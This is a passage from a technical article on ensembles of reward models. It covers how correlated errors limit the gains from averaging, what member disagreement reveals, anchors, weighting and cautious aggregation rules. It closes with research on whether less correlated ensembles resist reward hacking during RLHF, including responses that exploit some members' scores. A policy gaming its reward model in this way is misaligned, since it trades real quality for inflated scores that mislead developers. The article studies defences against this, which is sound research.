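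The formula also assumes that all members have the same offset for a given prompt. If they don't, the variance of their offsets adds to the disagreement on every response to that prompt, although it doesn't show which responses the members overrate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, therefore adopts the extra training term of Eisenstein and colleagues and describes it as crucial and often overlooked.

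These statements describe averages over many responses, but a developer usually wants to know which particular scores to distrust, and disagreement among the members doesn't always show this. Suppose the members' errors are jointly normal, with the same variance for every member and the same correlation for every pair, and that neither changes from one response to the next. Then the disagreement on a response is statistically independent of the average error on it. Disagreement can flag bad scores only if some responses are harder than others, in a way that increases both the members' individual errors and their shared error. Whether that happens has to be tested with data.

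### Does disagreement track error in practice?

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They wanted to use disagreement between reward models for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. If the models disagree on the comparisons they get wrong, labelling those comparisons should improve them more than labelling random ones.

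Every member of their ensembles began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a randomly initialized final layer. Each member was trained with a random weight of 2 or 0 on every comparison, so it learned from about half of the data. The main experiment used models of 417 million parameters and human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The algorithm could request 4,096 labels. For each label, it selected from 16 random comparisons the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

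Over five training runs, this did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing comparisons at random. Choosing the comparison with the prediction closest to 50% didn't either, nor did letting a randomly picked member choose. Disagreement may still have been informative, since the selection rule could have been poor, or the comparisons could all have been about equally useful.

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members predicts the ensemble's error. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble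 of three and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. At that peak, disagreement accounted for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the comparisons' error ranks.

The relation was real but weak, and many confident predictions were wrong even though the ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right roughly 80% of the time. An ensemble's confidence can be accurate overall without indicating which predictions are wrong.

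Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. That fits the formula, in which a higher error correlation means less disagreement. It also fits the earlier results of Christiano and colleagues, who gained from a similar selection rule in about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count. But Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from separately pretrained models, so their explanation is still a conjecture. They also tested only one task, judging summaries.

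*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured shared error directly in a related problem. Zerhoudi asked six language models to answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then compared the results with real survey answers. The six models had 58% of their error variance in common. Zerhoudi estimated part of this shared bias from seven of the countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but disagreement among the models did not change, because subtracting the same amount from every model's prediction preserves the differences between them.

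Disagreement still helped to identify invalid estimates, which Zerhoudi defined as those clearly off by more than ten percentage points. An invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%. Zerhoudi attributes the higher figure to the fact that about two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled in the difference. If so, subtracting the shared bias from the single-country estimates should also have raised their figure, but it stayed at about 71%. Even after Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of the differences with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining differences that could be judged were invalid, down from 63.7%.

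These were simulated survey respondents, not reward models. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to compare two responses to the same prompt, which cancels any constant offset in the scores for that prompt. A shared preference for long responses remains unless the two responses are equally long.

Evidence from reward models themselves has grown since 2022, though much of it concerns whether ensemble members disagree or whether their disagreement helps to choose data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring heads on top of one Gemma-2B model and found that they disagreed on standard test comparisons. It interprets this as meaningful variance in what the heads had learned, which may well be right. But heads that learn different things can still share their largest mistakes, particularly when they all take the same internal representation of the text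 as input.

*RewardUQ* comes closer to answering the question by counting confident mistakes. Each method gives a score and a margin of uncertainty, which for an ensemble is a multiple of the standard deviation of its members' scores. A preference counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The paper compared ensembles of small heads, ensembles of more extensively fine-tuned models and two single-model methods, and found that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and larger models tended to be more overconfident.

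Results on choosing data remain discouraging. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated responses with 30 language models and compared rules for choosing which two responses to each prompt a judge model should label. Their uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of small heads on a shared, frozen model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model after training on the chosen pairs:

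| Rule for choosing a pair | Mean of four benchmarks for the policy | RewardBench 2, for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Greatest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Selecting for uncertainty gave a worse policy than random selection. It gave a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The rule that did well on both measures also uses the uncertainty estimates, but it uses them to find pairs in which one response might be much better than the other.

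In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent advantage over random choice when selecting pairs for a policy that learns directly from preferences, but they measured uncertainty from the policy's own probabilities rather than from an ensemble. A small trial by Afrin and Shihab used disagreement among reward models. Policies trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher on average than those trained on random prompts, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069 over three training runs, so the trial is too small to show whether selecting by disagreement helps.

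This doesn't settle whether disagreement detects errors, because data can be unhelpful for other reasons. Two responses of nearly equal quality may cause a lot of disagreement and still teach a model little, whatever label they receive. The oracle experiment is better evidence, and in it disagreement was only weakly related to error. Developers still rely on disagreement. For example, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a reward model for reasoning steps that skips labelling wherever its ensemble is confident, so any mistake that all the heads make with confidence goes uncorrected.

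### Measuring errors against an anchor

Researchers can't detect shared error from the ensemble members' scores or disagreement alone, so they have to subtract an anchor's score from each member's score and correlate the differences across responses to the same prompt. The anchor can be a human label, a reward model kept out of the ensemble, or an exact checker, such as a program that compares an answer to a math problem with the known solution.

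The difficulty is that anchors make errors too. Suppose the anchor gives $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$, independent of the members' errors. Subtracting it turns each member's error $e_j$ into $e_j - \eta$. The same $\eta$ now appears in every column, so it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and to every covariance. The measured error correlation becomes

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

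If the anchor were as noisy as the members, the members' errors would appear to correlate at 0.5 even if they were independent. The anchor's noise $\eta$ therefore makes an ensemble look more redundant than it is. Measuring how much the members disagree would not reveal this, because $\eta$ cancels when members are compared with one another.

This formula has the same form as the one for score correlation, with $\tau^2$ in place of the variance of quality. Error correlation equals score correlation when the anchor gives every response the same score, because such an anchor misses all the variation in quality, and subtracting a constant from the scores doesn't change their correlation. Afrin and Shihab had such an anchor on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their small language model solved none of the problems, so the tests gave every response the same result.

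Two anchors can remove the noise. Subtract anchor 1 from one member's scores and anchor 2 from the other's, then take the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k) - \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, \eta_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, e_k) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1, \eta_2)$$

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. The same calculation with $j = k$ gives each member's true error variance, and the two together give the correlation. Afrin and Shihab checked the method on 200,000 simulated errors, for four members with an error correlation of 0.5. The true error variance of the mean was 0.625:

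| Variance of anchor noise | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The simulation made the anchors' errors independent, but real anchors may share errors. Two held-out reward models may have learned from the same preference data, or may both favour long and polished answers, as the ensemble's members do. Suppose the members and both anchors share one bias of variance $v$, and their errors are otherwise independent. The four terms are then $v - v - v + v = 0$, so the ensemble appears to have no shared error. Anchor noise therefore makes the members look more redundant than they are, while a bias the anchors share with the members makes them look less redundant. A held-out reward model probably has some of each, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

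Afrin and Shihab compared two possible anchors, reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On problems with at least one correct candidate answer, the Llama-based model ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the Mistral-based model 66%. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21.

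Neither figure shows that the anchors' errors are independent, because both are correlations between scores. The 0.42 could come from both anchors tracking quality, from shared errors, or from a mixture. If both anchors track quality, with errors independent of quality and of each other, their scores should correlate positively. Unless the −0.21 on open-ended prompts is due to chance in sampling, at least one of these conditions fails there, and the correction can't be trusted on those prompts.

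Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker paired with a held-out judge. An exact checker has zero error on the property it checks, so a second anchor is not strictly necessary where one exists. But such checkers cover a narrow range of tasks, and even there a guaranteed bound takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of responses to GSM8K problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the error variances they were trying to bound had a median of 0.017. They estimate that useful precision requires around 100,000 pairs.

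## Why should low error correlation make averaging more useful?

Averaging reward models cancels errors that differ between models and keeps errors that they share. The lower the correlation between the models' errors, the larger the part that cancels. The number of models, their error variance and the average pairwise correlation of their errors determine how much the ensemble gains.

### The variance of the average error

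Take $J$ members whose scores are on a common scale and whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(e_j) + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

The $J$ variances add up to $J\sigma^2$. Each covariance is a correlation multiplied by $\sigma^2$, so the $J(J-1)$ covariances add up to $J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2$. The average error is the sum divided by $J$, and dividing a quantity by $J$ divides its variance by $J^2$. Therefore

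$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho(J-1)}{J}\right)$$

With five members, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The same expression can also take the form

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}$$

Adding members shrinks $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/J$ towards zero but leaves $\rho\sigma^2$ unchanged. In the example, even a million members would leave an error variance of 0.5.

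Only the average correlation appears in the formula, so differences between pairs don't affect the variance if the average stays the same. Suppose an ensemble of four consists of two reward models with uncorrelated errors and one copy of each. Two of its six pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other four have a correlation of 0, so $\rho$ is 1/3. Four members whose correlations are all 1/3 have the same $\rho$, and averaging halves the error variance in both cases.

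If the average correlation between the members' errors is negative, the errors partly cancel, and averaging reduces error more than it would if they were independent. At the lower limit of $-1/(J-1)$, the errors cancel completely.

### The effective number of members

If the members' errors were uncorrelated, the error variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of members, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of uncorrelated members that would give the same error variance as the actual ensemble. Setting $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the variance above gives

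$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |

As $J$ grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ rises toward a ceiling of $1/\rho$. It reaches 90% of that ceiling when $J$ is $9(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is 36 reward models at a correlation of 0.2, nine at 0.5, and one at 0.9.

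The compute needed for scoring grows in proportion to the number of members, so past a certain size a developer does better to reduce the correlation than to add more. The average of five members with a correlation of 0.5 has an error variance of 0.6. Lowering it to 0.5 would take an unlimited number of further members with the same correlation, or a reduction in the correlation of the existing five to 0.375.

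Some measured ensembles are well into this range. The nine language models in Kohli's study, whose verdicts had a mean phi of 0.39, are worth about 2.2 independent ones by this formula, hence the "two effective votes" in the study's title. Using a held-out model as the anchor, Afrin and Shihab measured a $J_{\text{eff}}$ of about 1.5 for ensembles of four evaluators, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.56. Noise in that anchor would make the true $J_{\text{eff}}$ higher than 1.5, while a bias the anchor shares with the members would make it lower.

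### The same formula in surveys and random forests

The denominator $1+(J-1)\rho$ is much older than reward models. Survey designers often save on travel by interviewing several people in the same village, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview adds less information than one somewhere else would. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975) define the design effect in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* as the actual variance of a survey estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. In the foreword, Maurice Kendall derives $1+(n-1)\rho$ for a cluster of $n$ people from the variance of a sum, as above.

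In one survey example, clusters of 50 people have a design effect of 5.9, which implies a correlation of 0.10. The 50 interviews are then worth about 8.5 independent ones. Kendall expects correlations between 0 and 0.2 in practice, so large design effects in surveys come from large clusters. Reward model ensembles are much smaller than these clusters, but their errors can correlate far more strongly.

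Kish and colleagues also recommend carrying the correlation from one survey to another rather than the design effect, which depends on cluster size. This is sensible for ensembles too, because a $J_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.8 could describe two members with a correlation of about 0.11 or ten with a correlation of about 0.51. Only the pair would gain much from adding more members of the same kind.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, generalized the idea. They modelled information sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution and concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

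In machine learning, the formula is best known from random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. Breiman introduced them in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data and may use only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split. The textbook chapter *Random Forests*, from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses the variance formula to explain this design. Restricting the inputs makes the trees less alike, which lowers $\rho$, and this helps as long as $\sigma^2$ doesn't rise too much. On a dataset of spam emails, the chapter reports an error rate of 5.4% for trees that differ only in their resamples and 4.88% for a random forest. The gain over a single tree can be far larger. In Breiman's experiment on recognizing letters, individual trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and the forest was wrong 3.5% of the time.

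Breiman also derived an upper limit on a forest's error rate:

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

With two classes, the trees' strength $s$ is twice their average accuracy minus 1, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Trees that are right 80% of the time have a strength of 0.6, so the limit on the forest's error is about 9% at a correlation of 0.05. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 89%, which is useless because a single tree is wrong only 20% of the time. Breiman expected the limit to be loose and valued it for showing that a forest's error depends on both accuracy and correlation.

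The chapter reports that correlations between resampled trees are typically 0.05 or lower, but this figure isn't comparable to a $\rho$ for reward models. It describes how two trees' predictions at one fixed input would vary together across repeated draws of training data. The chapter distinguishes this from the average correlation between fitted trees across many inputs. Reward models under optimization stay fixed while the responses vary, so the relevant correlation is across responses. The difference matters most for biases. If every retrained tree overrated long answers by the same amount, the textbook's $\rho$ would not reflect it, because the formula there covers only variance. In a reward model ensemble, the same tendency counts as error and increases $\rho$.

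### From variance to accuracy

Less variance in the combined score should mean more correct choices between responses. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) work this out in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* for questions with two possible answers. For each model, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives the correct answer to the probability it gives the wrong one. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, this is the better response's score minus the worse one's, or the lead.

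They assume that the leads of all models follow a joint normal distribution over questions. In their simplest example, every lead has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of leads has correlation $\rho$. The average of $J$ leads then has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. The ensemble chooses correctly when this average is positive, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{J_{\text{eff}}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

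where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table gives the accuracy when $\sigma$ is 2:

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 79.8% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 84.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 86.8% | 76.0% | 70.1% |

As an ensemble grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if the members' leads are independent, but levels off at $\Phi\big(1/(\sigma\sqrt{\rho})\big)$ if they have any positive correlation. Even an unlimited ensemble still has a shared error of variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and it chooses wrongly whenever this error is below −1. At a correlation of 0.5, that happens on 24% of questions. Five independent members do as well as an unlimited ensemble with a correlation of 0.2.

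The model gives every question the same average lead, so a question that is hard for all members counts as a shared error even if no member has a bias. Real leads also may not be normally distributed. The exact percentages are therefore only illustrative. Under other distributions, a shared error that averaging can't remove will still limit accuracy if it is sometimes large enough to reverse the order of two responses.

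### From variance to exposure to search

Best-of-n puts more strain on an ensemble than a single comparison does, because it can pick the response with an unusually large error from a long list. Afrin and Shihab limit how large that error is likely to be. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the ensemble's average errors on $n$ responses to one prompt. The result needs an assumption about how often large errors occur, namely that for every number $\lambda$,

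$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

Statisticians call such an error sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. If the errors are normal, $v$ is the variance of the mean error, $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$.

The proof is short. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max z_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big] \;\le\; n\,e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

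The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. This gives the inequality on the left. The one in the middle holds because $e^{\lambda \max z_i}$ is one of the terms in the sum and the other terms are positive. The one on the right is the assumption, applied $n$ times. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max z_i] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

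The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max z_i] \le \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

This upper bound doesn't require the errors on different responses to be independent, but the real value can be much lower. The table compares the bound with the values that would hold if quality and average error were normal and independent across responses. It uses five members, n = 64, and a variance of 1 for both quality and each member's error.

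| Ensemble | Error variance of the mean | Bound on the largest error | Largest error if normal | Quality of the chosen response if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.66 |
| Five, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.69 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| Five, ρ = 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.01 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.14 |

A perfect scorer would choose responses with an average quality of 2.34. Averaging five members closes about 5% of the gap between one member and the perfect scorer when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about half of it when the correlation is 0.2.

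The bound depends on $v$ multiplied by $\log n$, and averaging divides $v$ by $J_{\text{eff}}$ when the errors are normal. The number of responses can therefore rise from $n$ to $n^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ before the ensemble's bound reaches that of a single member with $n$ responses. If the single member has 64 responses, a five-member ensemble reaches the same bound at 92 responses when the correlation is 0.9, 1,024 when it is 0.5 and about 104,000 when it is 0.2.

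A limit on the largest error also limits the loss of quality. Suppose the ensemble chooses response $a$ when response $b$ is the best. Since $a$ has the higher score, $q_a + z_a \ge q_b + z_b$, so the loss $q_b - q_a$ is at most $z_a - z_b$. This is no more than the gap between the largest and smallest errors, whose expected value is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$. For five members with a correlation of 0.5, this bound is about 4.5. In the normal example, choosing at random among the 64 responses would lose only 2.3 on average, so the bound is too weak to be useful here.

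Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds with simulated normal errors in 120 combinations of ensemble size, number of responses and correlation, using 50,000 prompts for each. The largest average error was at most 79% of its bound, and the loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound. Since they generated the errors to fit the assumptions, the simulations confirm the calculation and show how loose the bounds are, but they don't show that real reward models behave this way.

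The bound relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption, so a low $\rho$ protects against search only if the errors also have thin tails. Suppose an ensemble's average error is 10 on one response in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is only about 0.1, and using that as $v$ in the bound would give an expected largest error of at most 1.2 among 1,000 responses. The true expected value is about 6.3, because a search of that length finds at least one of the bad responses 63% of the time. This error also satisfies the assumption, but only with a $v$ much larger than its variance.

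The result extends to searches that use earlier scores to decide which response to try next, but only if the assumption still holds given all the earlier responses and scores. That is a strong condition for RLHF, where training moves the policy towards whatever the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab don't claim that their guarantee covers RLHF.

### When a weaker member helps

So far, all members have had the same error variance. In practice, a developer may only be able to reduce the correlation by adding a less accurate reward model. Let the first model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the second's $s\sigma$, with correlation $\rho$. The mean of their two scores has error variance

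$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + s^2 + 2\rho s)}{4}$$

It beats the first model alone if this is less than $\sigma^2$, which means $s^2 + 2\rho s < 3$. Adding $\rho^2$ to both sides turns the left into $(s+\rho)^2$, so the condition is

$$s < -\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2+3}$$

| ρ | Largest useful error standard deviation, relative to the first model | Largest useful error variance, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
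| 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

If two reward models have independent errors, averaging them is more accurate than using the first alone as long as the second has less than three times the first's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging no longer helps when the second model's error variance is even 11% higher than the first's.

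$J_{\text{eff}}$ can be misleading when members differ in accuracy. Afrin and Shihab extend it to this case by dividing the members' average error variance by the error variance of their mean. Suppose two members have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4. Their average error variance is 2.5, and the error variance of their mean is 1.25, so $J_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. But the better member has an error variance of 1, so using it alone is better than averaging. $J_{\text{eff}}$ measures the gain over a typical member, so a developer also needs to compare the ensemble with its best member.

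### Weighting the members

Equal weights are often not the best choice. Let member $j$ have weight $w_j$, with weights that add up to 1 so that the combined score still contains the full quality $q$. The weights with the least error variance have a simple property: every member's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If member 1's covariance were higher than member 2's, moving a little weight from member 1 to member 2 would reduce the variance. Writing $C$ for the matrix of error covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, this condition makes $Cw$ a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, so

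$$w = \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{with error variance } \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

If all members have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation, equal weights are best. Unequal weights help when some members are more redundant or less accurate than others.

If an ensemble contains five identical copies of one reward model and a sixth member with independent errors of the same variance, equal weighting gives the copies five sixths of the total weight. The error variance is then $(25+1)/36$, or about 0.72 of a single member's, which is equivalent to averaging about 1.4 independent members. Giving the sixth member half of the weight and each copy a tenth reduces the error variance to 0.5 of a single member's. This is equivalent to averaging 2 independent members, the most that any weighting can achieve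 because the ensemble contains only two distinct models.

The best weight can also be negative. For the pair of models above, the second model's weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{1-\rho s}{1+s^2-2\rho s}$$

If the second model's error standard deviation is 1.5 times the first's and their errors correlate at 0.5, an equal-weight mean is worse than the first model alone. Giving the second model a weight of 0.14 is slightly better, reducing the error variance to 96% of the first model's. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the best weight is −0.64. The second model's errors are then mostly larger versions of the first's, so subtracting part of its score cancels some of the first model's errors and reduces the variance to 78%. Negative weights are risky because they raise a response's combined score when the second model scores it lower. Developers can forbid them, but Afrin and Shihab note that finding the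 best weights then requires numerical optimization instead of the formula.

Estimating $C$ requires an anchor, but independent anchor noise does less harm here than in estimating $\rho$. It adds the same amount to the error variance of every combination whose weights sum to 1, so it doesn't change which combination is best. An anchor that shares a bias with some of the members does more harm, because those members will appear more accurate than they are and receive too much weight.

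Nearly identical ensemble members also make the weights hard to estimate. The data contain little information about how to divide weight between them, and small errors in the estimated covariances can produce huge weights of opposite sign.

Wang and colleagues tested weights of this kind on school mathematics problems. One of four small language models generated up to 200 answers to each problem, and the average log-probabilities that all four gave to each answer served as the scores. Their formula, $C^{-1}\mu$, also takes account of $\mu$, the average lead that each model gives to correct answers over wrong ones. They estimated both quantities from 200 problems and tested on the others. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly:

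| Model generating the answers | That model alone | Equal weights | Weights that ignore correlations | Weights that use correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

With answers from Qwen2, using correlations gave a clear gain over ignoring them. It made almost no difference with Qwen3 or Phi-3.5, and with Gemma-3 it erased the benefit of the ensemble. Wang and colleagues suspect that small estimation errors had a large effect with Gemma-3, because the condition number of the covariance matrix, which measures this sensitivity, was 4,257, compared with 42 to 95 for the other three. That is probably part of the explanation, but the weights that ignore correlations also did much worse than equal weights with Gemma-3, so the normal model may have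 fitted the scores badly as well. Choosing the weights by direct trial on the same 200 problems was more reliable. It reached 62.8% with Gemma-3 and matched or beat every column of the table with the other three.

These were language models that scored answers by probability, not reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining evaluators and found that covariance-based weights did not reliably select better responses than the plain mean.

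### Do learned weights favour independence or accuracy?

The formula for the best weights gives more weight to models that are accurate and independent, but which property matters more in a given ensemble is an empirical question. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) examined this with 15 language models that estimated the probability of events on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on the future. Douven fitted a logistic regression with one weight per model on 160 questions, then tested it on 94 questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended.

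The Brier score measured performance. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The learned weights scored 0.241 and the plain mean scored 0.313.

Douven found that the absolute size of a model's weight in the regression had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the independence of the model's errors and −0.08 with its individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. The regression therefore seems to have used many models to correct others, rather than simply giving the most accurate ones the largest weights.

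There are several reasons for caution. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. The regression was also fitted to questions whose answers some models may have seen in training, so their errors there may have had a different pattern. And answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the plain mean and nearly as good as the learned weights.

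Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making less confident predictions. For instance, Douven found that a formula using only the difference between two models' probabilities scored 0.243, but this formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. The learned weights did carry some information, since they ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean. The result supports the idea that a less accurate model can be valuable if its errors are different, but it is weak evidence that independence matters more than accuracy in general.

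### Why cautious rules stop being cautious

Taking the minimum score, or the mean minus a penalty for spread, is meant to guard against responses that only some members overrate. Both methods depend on differences between the members' scores, which shrink as correlation rises. Expected disagreement is proportional to $1-\rho$, so the penalty disappears as $\rho$ approaches 1. The gap between the minimum and the mean disappears too, because the lowest of $J$ numbers can't be more than $\sqrt{J-1}$ standard deviations below their mean.

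For five members with normal errors of variance 1, no differences in offset and the same correlation for every pair, the figures are:

| ρ | Average drop from the mean to the minimum | Expected variance of the scores | Error variance of the mean | Error variance of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
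| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, the cautious rules don't help at any correlation. The average drop is the same for every response, so it can't affect which one scores highest. The remaining variation in the drop is unrelated to the ensemble's average error, so it only adds noise. This is why the minimum has a higher error variance than the mean.

Cautious rules are useful when a response has a feature that exploits some members and not others. Suppose that five members would all give a response a score of 0, but a misleading phrase makes some of them score it 3:

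| Members that overrate the response | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.84 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The penalties more than cancel the error when one or two members make it, but are too small to cancel it when four do. Taking the minimum protects against the error unless all five members make it. The average correlation doesn't fully determine how often all five fail together, but as it approaches 1, a response that exploits one member will almost always exploit the rest.

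## Do less correlated ensembles resist reward hacking better?

In the main test so far, less correlated ensembles resisted reward hacking moderately better, though not in every setting. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. Members from separate runs agreed less, and their ensembles usually chose better responses and resisted reward hacking for longer during RLHF. The reward models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to current ones.

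### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues built their reward models from T5, a family of language models from Google. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of these models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

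These 25 models form a grid with one row for each pretraining run. Five models from one row make a finetune ensemble, and one model from each row makes a pretrain ensemble. Both draw on the same grid, so their members are about equally accurate on average, and a difference between the ensembles should come from how the members' errors combine. Quality also accounts for roughly the same share of score variance in every row, so if two models from one row have more strongly correlated scores than two models from different rows, their errors must be more strongly correlated too.

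The experiments covered three tasks. Two used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a digital assistant. In the third, the reward models learned from labels on single examples to judge whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

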